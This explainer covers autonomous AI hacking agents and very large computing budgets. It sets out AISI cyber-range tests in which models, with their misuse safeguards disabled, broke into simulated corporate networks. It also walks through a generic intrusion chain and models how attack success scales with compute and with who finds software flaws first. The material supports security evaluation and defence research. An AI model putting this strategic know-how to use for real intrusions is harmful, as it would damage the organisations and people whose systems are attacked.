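# AI hackers with very large computing power: attack, defence and cyberterrorism

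## What an AI hacker is and how attack and defence are compared

An AI hacker is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does most or all of the work of breaking into computers without a person directing each step. Much of the concern is about those with very large computing power, whose operators can put more effort into an intrusion than any human team could and can outspend the organisations under attack. Such a system might help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. It might also make cyberterrorism (roughly, attacks through computers by non-state groups that aim to cause serious harm or fear for a political end) easier to commit or to prevent.

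The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had completed an attack on a small and weakly defended range. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected range in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted any route for them to find. The tests ran with the models' safeguards against misuse disabled, and no security staff were watching the network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer-security agency, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove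 AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to assist their operations.

A contest in which one side has far more computing power is still hypothetical. AISI's successful runs were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run by the faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $168. An attacker with $168 million could pay for a million such runs and would be a very different opponent from the one AISI tested.

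The debate over whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is older than AI hackers. In 2001 the security engineer Ross Anderson used a short calculation about software errors to argue that attackers have the easier job, since they need to find only one flaw while defenders must find them all. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven automated systems had ten hours to find flaws in unfamiliar software, attack one another and repair themselves. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last. Bruce Schneier, a security writer at Harvard, took that result as a starting point in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He guessed that machines would routinely beat the human teams in less than a decade, but that fully autonomous attacks were still years away. Schneier uses "hack" for the clever subversion of any system of rules,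 including the tax code. For computers, he forecast a dangerous transition followed by an advantage for defenders. A software company could run an AI flaw-finder on its own code before selling it, but old code that nobody can update would remain vulnerable in the meantime. He limited that forecast to flaws in software. For attacks on live networks, where defensive systems would have to notice an intruder and respond, he thought nobody knew enough to predict the winner.

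### One intrusion, from first access to goal

Suppose an operator directs an AI hacker to copy engineering plans from a server deep inside the network of a fictional regional water company.

An AI hacker is built around a model, a program that its developers have trained on enormous amounts of text and code. Other software lets the model repeatedly run commands, read the results and choose its next step until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. A model working in this way is called an agent. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word. The computing power used to run a finished model, as opposed to training it, is called inference compute. Each token takes some inference compute to process, so token counts roughly measure how much work a run took. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the AISI test used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours.

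The agent starts with the machines that the water company exposes to the internet. One of them has a vulnerability, an error in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. The software's maker learned of the error a month ago and published a patch, an update that removes it, but the company has not installed the patch. The vulnerability is now an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known and the maker has fixed it, but machines without the patch are still exposed. The agent writes an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability, and gets in.

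The AI hacker starts with an ordinary employee's access, which does not include the plans. It finds a password that someone left in a shared file and uses it to move to better-connected machines. This step relies on careless password storage and requires no software flaw.

The server that holds the plans has every patch installed. Anyone can download the software it runs, so the agent searches a copy on its operator's computers until it finds a flaw that the maker does not know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, and no fix for it exists yet. The agent uses a second exploit to break into the server and copy the plans. If the maker later patches the flaw, the zero-day becomes an n-day for everyone who is slow to update.

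Real intrusions follow much the same course. Schneier describes how, in 2017, hackers from the Chinese military entered Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a vulnerability in a common web-software package. They found usernames and passwords that gave them access to more of the network, and over four months they took personal information about 147 million people. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) points out that the stages of an intrusion often depend on one another and that some recur several times. A single stage that stays slow therefore keeps the whole campaign slow.

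### What an operator can do with more computing power

Extra inference compute can allow a deeper search, using more tokens on a single problem. Bengio and colleagues describe one form of this, inference-time scaling, in which developers let a model use more computing power to produce intermediate steps before its final answer. They report especially large gains on complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science. In the water company's case, depth matters most at the last server, where the agent has to find an error that everyone else has missed.

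An operator can also use computing power to run many attempts in parallel, such as a thousand copies of the agent against one water company, or one copy against each of a thousand companies. Lohn observes that defenders will notice and block a flood of attacks from a single device, so an attacker who wants to attack at this scale also needs many devices spread around the internet.

The remaining use is faster action, which shortens the time between steps. Lohn expects little change in tasks that computers already do quickly, such as scanning a network or downloading a file, and more in slow, intricate work such as finding vulnerabilities, taking apart unfamiliar programs and writing patches. Attackers also sometimes go slowly on purpose, because a sudden burst of activity sets off alarms.

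An operator can partly trade one use of computing power for another, such as by running more agents in parallel to finish a task sooner. A hundred agents can speed up a search through a large program if it splits into a hundred independent pieces, but a chain of steps in which each depends on the last can't be divided that way. Defenders can use computing power in all these ways too, so a large increase in it does not by itself determine the balance between attack and defence.

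### Measuring the balance

Scholars of war between states call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. They usually measure it as a ratio of investments. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes two versions. In Sean Lynn-Jones's version, the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in its defence. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

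The two versions look interchangeable, but Garfinkel and Dafoe spotted a difference. Under Lynn-Jones's version the ratio is a constant, so if $3 million overcomes $1 million then $6 million must overcome $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to whatever the defender actually spent, which leaves it free to change as spending grows. Both versions also treat victory as certain once the attacker has paid enough. That suits cyberattacks badly, since an attacker there buys a chance of success, or a partial success. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own measure removes both assumptions:

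$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D)=S^*\}}$$

Here $D$ is the defender's investment, $A$ is the attacker's, $F(A,D)$ is the degree of success the attacker can expect from those investments, and $S^*$ is the degree of success in question. If a company spends $1 million on defence and an attacker needs $250,000 for an even chance of getting in, the value is 4. A higher number means an easier attack, the reverse of Lynn-Jones's ordering. Investment could also be measured in computing power instead of dollars. The measure is useful because its value can change when both sides multiply their investment by a thousand. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for software flaws, growth in both investments helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

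Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, prefers a different measure. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she compares the benefit of offence minus its cost with the benefit of defence minus its cost. The two measures can give different results. Suppose a manufacturer spends $1 million protecting its designs, and a rival would have to spend $3 million to steal them. The investment ratio is 3:1 in the defender's favour. But if the designs are worth $20 million to the rival, the theft nets $17 million, while the defence nets the manufacturer $4 million by averting a $5 million loss, so Slayton's measure favours the attacker.

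The opposite disagreement is also possible. Suppose a thief could beat another company's $1 million defence for $50,000, a ratio of 1:20, but would get only a customer list that sells for $30,000. The defence is easy to beat, but the thief would lose $20,000. This case becomes more important as AI hackers get cheaper. If the attack cost only a few hundred dollars, the customer list would be worth stealing, and so would many other things that used to be safe because stealing them wasn't worth the effort.

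Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. She judges that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the programme back by less than three months. The defence did well on cost alone, but the value each side placed on Iran's nuclear programme was far greater than what either spent, so the expense did not deter either side.

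Slayton adds that skilled labour was the main cost on both sides, and that the attackers spent much of their money on intelligence. Details such as how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges are not generally stored on a computer. An AI hacker with enormous computing power could replace much of the skilled labour, but searching a network would not reveal details that nobody has written down.

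The investment ratio measures how hard an attack is, and Slayton's comparison bears on whether anyone would want to make the attack. Slayton thinks a balance between attack and defence is meaningful only for specific operations between specific adversaries. Lohn also opposes looking for a single number, and cites published cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. He would rather ask whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in each part of the contest.

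### The standing advantages of each side

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, then worked through how AI might strengthen or weaken each one. He sorted many of the effects under speed, scale and access to expertise, which correspond roughly to faster action, parallel attempts and deeper search. The table gives the main arguments, translated into these last three terms.

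| Advantage | Side | Why it holds | Uses of computing power that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Attacker | A failed attempt often costs little, and a single way in can achieve the goal | Parallel attempts and deeper search, for both sides |
| Choice of target | Attacker | A criminal can pick the hospital or school with the worst defences | Deeper search by defenders, which leaves fewer easy targets |
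| Choice of time | Attacker | An attacker can strike just after a flaw becomes public | Faster action, in writing exploits and in patching |
| No need for reliability | Attacker | Defenders have to keep services running; attackers can live with failures | Faster action, which restarts and downtime limit for defenders; parallel testing of updates |
| Greater numbers | Defender | Nearly everyone defends, and one defender's discovery can protect the rest | Parallel attempts, which add agents on both sides |
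| Ownership of the ground | Defender | The defender sets connections and permissions, and can refuse faulty software | Deeper search for weak settings; faster reconfiguration |
| Several barriers | Defender | An intruder has to pass all of them, and one misstep can expose it | Faster action and parallel attempts |
| Attack takes time | Defender | Stages of an intrusion often wait on one another | Faster action, up to the pace of the slowest stage |
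| Computing power on the spot | Defender | The defender can install as much as it can afford beside its own data | All three, for the part of an attack that happens inside the network |

Lohn does not weigh these arguments against one another, and he calls his assessments preliminary. He wrote when AI still needed step-by-step guidance for most work. Some of his judgements depend on AI reaching what he calls the expert level, where a system chooses its own course of action from a general instruction. The models in AISI's December test appear to have reached this level in attack, at least on an unwatched simulated network.

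The most cited argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. The strength of this argument depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Lohn imagines a strong defensive agent that finds and closes a million possible ways in, facing a weak attacker that finds only a thousand. If each side draws at random from a much larger pool, the defender will probably have missed some of the attacker's thousand, and any one of them is enough. A poorly equipped attacker can then beat a well-equipped defender. If the stronger agent instead finds everything the weaker one finds and more, the attacker has no way in until it is as capable as the defender, so the side with more computing power tends to win.

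Lohn is not convinced that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. He notes that this would follow from the common wisdom that the best attackers will breach any target given enough time. But that claim relies on many undiscovered flaws remaining, and defenders working at AI scale might find and fix most of them.

Defenders benefit from greater numbers because they can pool what they learn. When one organisation detects a new technique, security companies can warn thousands of others, often automatically. Attackers who share tools on hacking forums risk revealing them to defenders, who may be reading the same forums. AI does not obviously change this, except where a flaw is hard to patch even once it is widely known, as with hardware errors.

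An intruder needs speed as well as skill to get past several barriers. To send instructions to a machine it controls, it may have to get past a firewall, then antivirus software, then monitoring for unusual behaviour. If the barriers are meant to delay the intruder until someone notices, the result depends on whether AI speeds up detection more than it speeds up the intruder. Defenders can also add delays, for instance by holding large file transfers until a person approves them, though this is less convenient.

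The catalogue entry most relevant to very large computing power favours the defender. However many processors an attacker owns, they are outside the victim's network. Once in, the agent has to run on whatever memory and processing the victim's machines can spare without anyone noticing, or else exchange data with its operator's computers, which may also give it away. In Lohn's example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for vulnerabilities, but an intruder can neither scan it in place nor send it out without risking detection. The restriction does not apply to work the attacker can do outside the victim's network. In the water company case, the operator searched for the zero-day entirely on its own machines, on a copy that anyone could download, so it could use every processor it had.

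## How computing power turns into successful attacks

Until late 2025, giving an AI hacker more tokens rarely helped, because models lost track of what they had tried and could not recover from mistakes. Larger token budgets now help, and much of the public evidence on what they achieve comes from AISI's tests.

### How AISI tests an AI hacker

Some of the tests are short exercises called capture-the-flag tasks. The agent has to find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cyber ranges are much harder because the agent has to carry out many such attacks in sequence across a network.

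AISI did most of its early 2026 work on a range called The Last Ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts inside the network, as if a break-in had already succeeded. The designers planted a chain of vulnerabilities leading from there to control of the whole network, and divided it into 32 steps, beginning with a survey of the surroundings. The score is the number of steps the agent completes. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole chain, and later raised the estimate to 20. A smaller range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, the kind of network that runs physical machinery.

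*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes runs capped at 50 million tokens for a capture-the-flag task and 100 million for The Last Ones. The cap covers everything the model reads and writes, including its intermediate reasoning. Because the model rereads much of its working history before each action, a 100-million-token run contains far less than 100 million tokens of new text. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary written by the model. The agent learns whether it has finished the task, but gets no hint about partial progress. AISI usually makes five or ten runs per model because results vary a lot between attempts.

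These early ranges had no defensive software or security staff, and AISI did not penalise agents for actions that would set off alarms on a real network, so an agent could fail as often as its budget allowed.

### The logarithmic law

In March 2026 AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. In one scenario, the best single run completed 22 of 32 steps, work that would take a human expert about six hours. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

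A logarithmic law means that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, whatever the budget was before. Let $S(B)$ be the average number of steps an agent completes with a budget of $B$ tokens, $B_0$ a starting budget and $k$ the gain per doubling. Then

$$S(B) = S(B_0) + k\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

The published averages for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in the study, give a rough value for $k$. It completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an average of 16 with 100 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added a little under two steps.

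A thousandfold budget is only ten doublings, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and a millionfold budget is twenty. To get Opus 4.6 from 16 steps to all 32 at the same rate, an operator would need eight or nine more doublings, or several hundred times the budget. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run with this model at roughly $85, so one attack on a small, undefended network would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

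Success rates on capture-the-flag tasks follow the same pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an average gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If this trend continued, a thousandfold increase to 50 billion tokens would raise the success rate to about 84%.

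An operator who cares about money would probably stop long before that. AISI did this work with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities, and they looked at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeed. It then rose because the extra tokens were going into runs in which the agent had already made a fatal mistake or was stuck on a problem it could not solve.

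The mix of tasks partly explains the law. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks with the time a skilled person takes. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time. A minute's work took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions. If a test's tasks are spread evenly across these orders of magnitude, each doubling of the budget brings roughly the same number of extra tasks within reach, so the average success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget.

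A single attack may not follow this law. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. An operator with one target gains little from a budget below the threshold for that attack, but may achieve the whole goal with a budget somewhat above it. The law describes an average over many problems, so it is a better guide for attacking a variety of targets than for attacking a particular one.

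### Better models and bigger budgets

AISI also tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how many hours a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds in 80% of attempts. AISI timed experts on over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models could be compared. Under that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

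In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. The estimates rest on a small number of models, and only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

Those figures let us compare the effect of a larger token budget with that of a better model. AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the leading models from about two hours to about 14, though the upper figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. With 20 times the tokens, the models could manage tasks seven times as long. That is 2.8 doublings of the horizon, or about 13 months of progress at the February rate.

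Computing power looks more useful when measured by the length of task a model can manage than by the number of steps it completes. With the same twentyfold increase, another recent model went from 40 minutes to four hours, a factor of six. If gains of that size continued, a budget 1,000 times larger would make the manageable task something like 60 to 90 times longer, which could turn a day's work into several months' work. The average score rises slowly with the budget because the test's tasks vary so widely in length. An operator who needs one long task done may care much more about the length a model can manage than about its score.

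Switching to a better model is still a cheaper way to improve results than buying more tokens. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps with OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, from February 2026. At the rate of return estimated above, gaining those 8.1 steps without changing models would take about 20 times as many tokens. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps at 100 million tokens. To match it, an operator still using Opus 4.6 would have needed around ten times as many tokens on every target.

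The two kinds of improvement also reinforce each other, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. The trend AISI fitted to the past year's models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Someone with enormous computing power therefore gets the most from it with a current model, and the open-weight models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by some months.

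### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. In April 2026 it failed on another range, Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. A month later AISI reported that a newer version of the model had solved both ranges. The token budget had not grown, so the improvement came from the model.

AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design and build with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through,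 but on 1 December AISI announced that two had.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
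| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and protective software on individual machines, according to Help Net Security. The corporate, management and research parts of the network have separate systems of accounts. The agent had a machine connected to the network but no login, and its goal was to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research section's main administrator. AISI told it nothing else. The two successful models treated the job as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen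 this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

One would not expect a smooth logarithmic curve to jump from no successes to success in every attempt within a few months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million Opus 4.6 used to get halfway through a much easier range. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with many times the tokens, but the improvement here came from the model.

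AISI published a long list of limits with the result, and several of them made the attack easier than a real one. A configuration error in a router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but they had skipped most of the entry stage. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers, who described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI intends to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

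The machines ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what it detected. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation. These included Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine. The systems' patches dated from before September, while the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in mid-November. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. The goal was narrow, since a real thief would still have to find the valuable files and get them out.

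The network's size and layout could have affected the result in either direction. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on most organisations, which depend on cloud services to check who is logging in. But it has no real users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old systems that build up in a working company. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh, of the NCSC, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

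The agents had no internet access, and AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It barely improved at evading detection, a skill that Zero Energy did not test, scoring 52% compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks against what it called fully hardened targets.

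### Budgets far beyond those tested

AISI's range studies used at most 100 million tokens per run. An operator with very large computing power could use thousands or millions of times that, and there are good reasons to doubt that the logarithmic trend continues that far.

Measured success must eventually stop rising with computing power, partly because a cyber range has a fixed number of steps and a success rate can't exceed 100%. It may level off earlier if the model can't solve a necessary problem with any amount of computing power, or if the target has no attack route to find.

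The evidence on where that happens is mixed. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. In a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. But results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, suggest that such gains may not continue for every software-engineering task. On a set of medical questions, every model that AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work. Hacking allows this, because the agent can run an exploit and see whether it works.

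Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured the slowdown directly, but on tasks other than hacking. They gave four commercial and open agents 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Their baseline was to start afresh many times and keep the best result.

The return on that baseline can be calculated without knowing anything about the problem. Suppose one person makes $n$ independent attempts and another makes $m$ attempts of the same kind. Each of the $n+m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first person made the best one are $n$ to $m$. On the Elo scale, used for chess ratings, odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 points. Ten times as many attempts are therefore always worth 400 points. This means that blind repetition also raises the rating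 in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

The agents improved faster than this at first, but their gains later shrank. At the largest budgets, all four would have gained more by starting a new session than by continuing the old one. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points (odds of between four and five to one) and ten short sessions by 355 points. The strongest human contestants in past programming competitions kept improving for days and overtook the agents, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people learning about a problem as they work on it.

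This may not fully apply to intrusions, because an intruder either reaches the goal or does not, whereas every small improvement counts on a packing problem. Repeating an attack helps only if a single attempt has some chance of working. The agents also ran on older models than the two that solved Zero Energy. AISI saw those two combine what they had learned across several systems, so the weakness may be shrinking.

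A single run a thousand times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would take about 21 months, and the target's software, passwords and staff would change in that time. An operator with a vast budget would therefore mostly have to use it to run many agents at once. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where an agent works in a lasting environment and builds on its earlier actions, as it would in an intrusion. But each of their attempts had at most 30 million tokens, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that dividing the budget becomes worthwhile after longer sessions. A sensible operator would probably let each agent run until its progress slowed and then use the rest of the budget to run more agents.

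All of AISI's curves come from networks where the only penalty for a failed attempt was the tokens it used. On a network with an alert security team, each additional probe gives the team another chance to notice the attack, and past some point more activity could lower the odds of success.

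## Who finds a software flaw first

An attacker looking for a zero-day competes with defenders who can search the same program. In simple models of this contest, the outcome can depend on both the total amount of searching and who does more of it.

### A part-time hacker against a state

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer, and Brian, whose job is to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000. Anderson supposed that the product contains a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would run into it once in a billion hours on average. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, so he can test for 10 million hours a year.

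On these assumptions, anyone who tests the product finds a bug about once every 1,000 hours. In a year, Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total. Although Brian does 10,000 times as much work, there is only a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Anderson gave the figures as 100,000 and 10%, which are ten times too high for his inputs, but the correction strengthens his argument.

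Now suppose that AI multiplies both sides' testing by the same factor, $m$. Paddy finds about $m$ bugs. Brian's original 10 million hours are a hundredth of a billion, so the chance that he has missed any particular bug is $e^{-m/100}$. The number of unpatched bugs that Paddy can expect to hold after a year is therefore about

$$m\,e^{-m/100}$$

| Testing by both sides | Bugs Paddy finds | Chance that Brian has missed each one | Unpatched bugs Paddy holds |
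|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2001 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Brian has 10,000 times Paddy's resources in every row. Paddy's position improves until Brian's testing reaches a billion hours a year, the average time it takes to find a given bug, and then worsens very quickly. At about 650 times the original effort, Paddy is back to one unpatched bug, and at 1,000 times he will probably have none.

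The result is very different if only Paddy gets the computing power. With a thousand times his original hours, and Brian's unchanged, Paddy would know of about 990 unpatched bugs at the end of the year.

Anderson considered some ways out of what he called a statistical trap. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find one as quickly as before. That was an obstacle for a part-time hacker, but an AI hacker's operator could run more copies of the agent. A single change might also remove a whole class of bugs. For example, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) might eliminate a common type of memory error. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would accept this, because it would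 make life harder for application developers.

### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a more general model of the same contest. Let $N$ be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and measure each side's effort in units that yield one expected find. With attacker effort $A$ and defender effort $D$, the number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

$$E[S] = \min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

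The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed $N$. The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given one of them. The table gives the results for a system with ten flaws.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Zero-days for an attacker who finds all ten flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
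| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the rise and fall in the middle column offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. When both sides search only a little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender hasn't found, an effect called gap exploitation. Since the number of flaws is finite, a defender who keeps searching eventually reaches saturation, where it has found nearly all of them and few gaps are left.

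The right-hand column shows the case of an attacker with overwhelming computing power. Its values never rise, because the attacker has already found every flaw and can still use any that the defender has missed. Each fix helps the defender, but the defender is safe only once every flaw is fixed. If a product has a million flaws and the defender has found 99% of them, this attacker still has 10,000.

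For simplicity, the formula assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, that the two sides find flaws independently, and that finds grow in proportion to effort. It also leaves out n-days, since it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed their assumptions one at a time and still got OD-scaling, though relaxing them can change how much searching the defender has to do before the balance shifts in its favour.

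### Whether the flaws run out

If defenders are using up a finite stock of flaws, new finds in an old program should become rarer. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this pattern in a public database of vulnerabilities. He followed four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, and found a clear decline only for 1999. He could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate, which would mean the stock was so large that finding and fixing flaws had barely reduced it.

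Andy Ozment, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the database was too unreliable for this purpose, since its dates could be wrong by months and many flaws were missing. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, he used the change records of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, to work out when each flaw had entered the code. Over 30 months, people found 39 flaws that had been present in version 2.2. Two of the statistical models he tried fitted the data acceptably. One implied that about four flaws remained, and the other about eleven. He warned that models in which the supply of flaws does not run down might fit too. A later analysis with more data still found that the rate of discovery declined in the older code, but the decline started later and was slower.

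OpenBSD was a favourable case because its code changed slowly. Most software keeps growing, and AI systems now write a lot of the new code. Suppose that programmers add $g$ flaws a year and that defenders then find and fix a fraction $f$ of all the flaws present. The number left at the end of each year settles at

$$\frac{g\,(1-f)}{f}$$

If software gains 1,000 new flaws a year and defenders find half of the flaws present each year, about 1,000 will always remain. If they find 90%, 111 remain, and if they find 99%, 10 remain. Doubling the number of new flaws doubles the number that remain, unless defenders also find a larger share. To keep the number at 1,000, they would have to find two-thirds of the flaws each year instead of half.

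So AI-written code does not by itself prevent something close to saturation, but defenders have to search faster than the code grows. They have an advantage because a software company can search its new code before any attacker has a copy. Anderson notes in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that experienced testers expect most bugs to be in recently added code.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

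Lohn's weak attacker could beat a strong defender because they found mostly different flaws, and Rescorla expected little overlap in practice. If so, most of the flaws a defender finds and fixes are ones that no attacker was going to use. Ozment found evidence against Rescorla's view in Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. That share is high given that a second report could count only if it arrived while Microsoft was still working on the patch, which usually took less than three months.

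Attackers' own collections would be better evidence, but they are secret. RAND, an American research organisation, obtained one, containing more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. RAND's study of it, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), estimated that other people discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in such a stockpile over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

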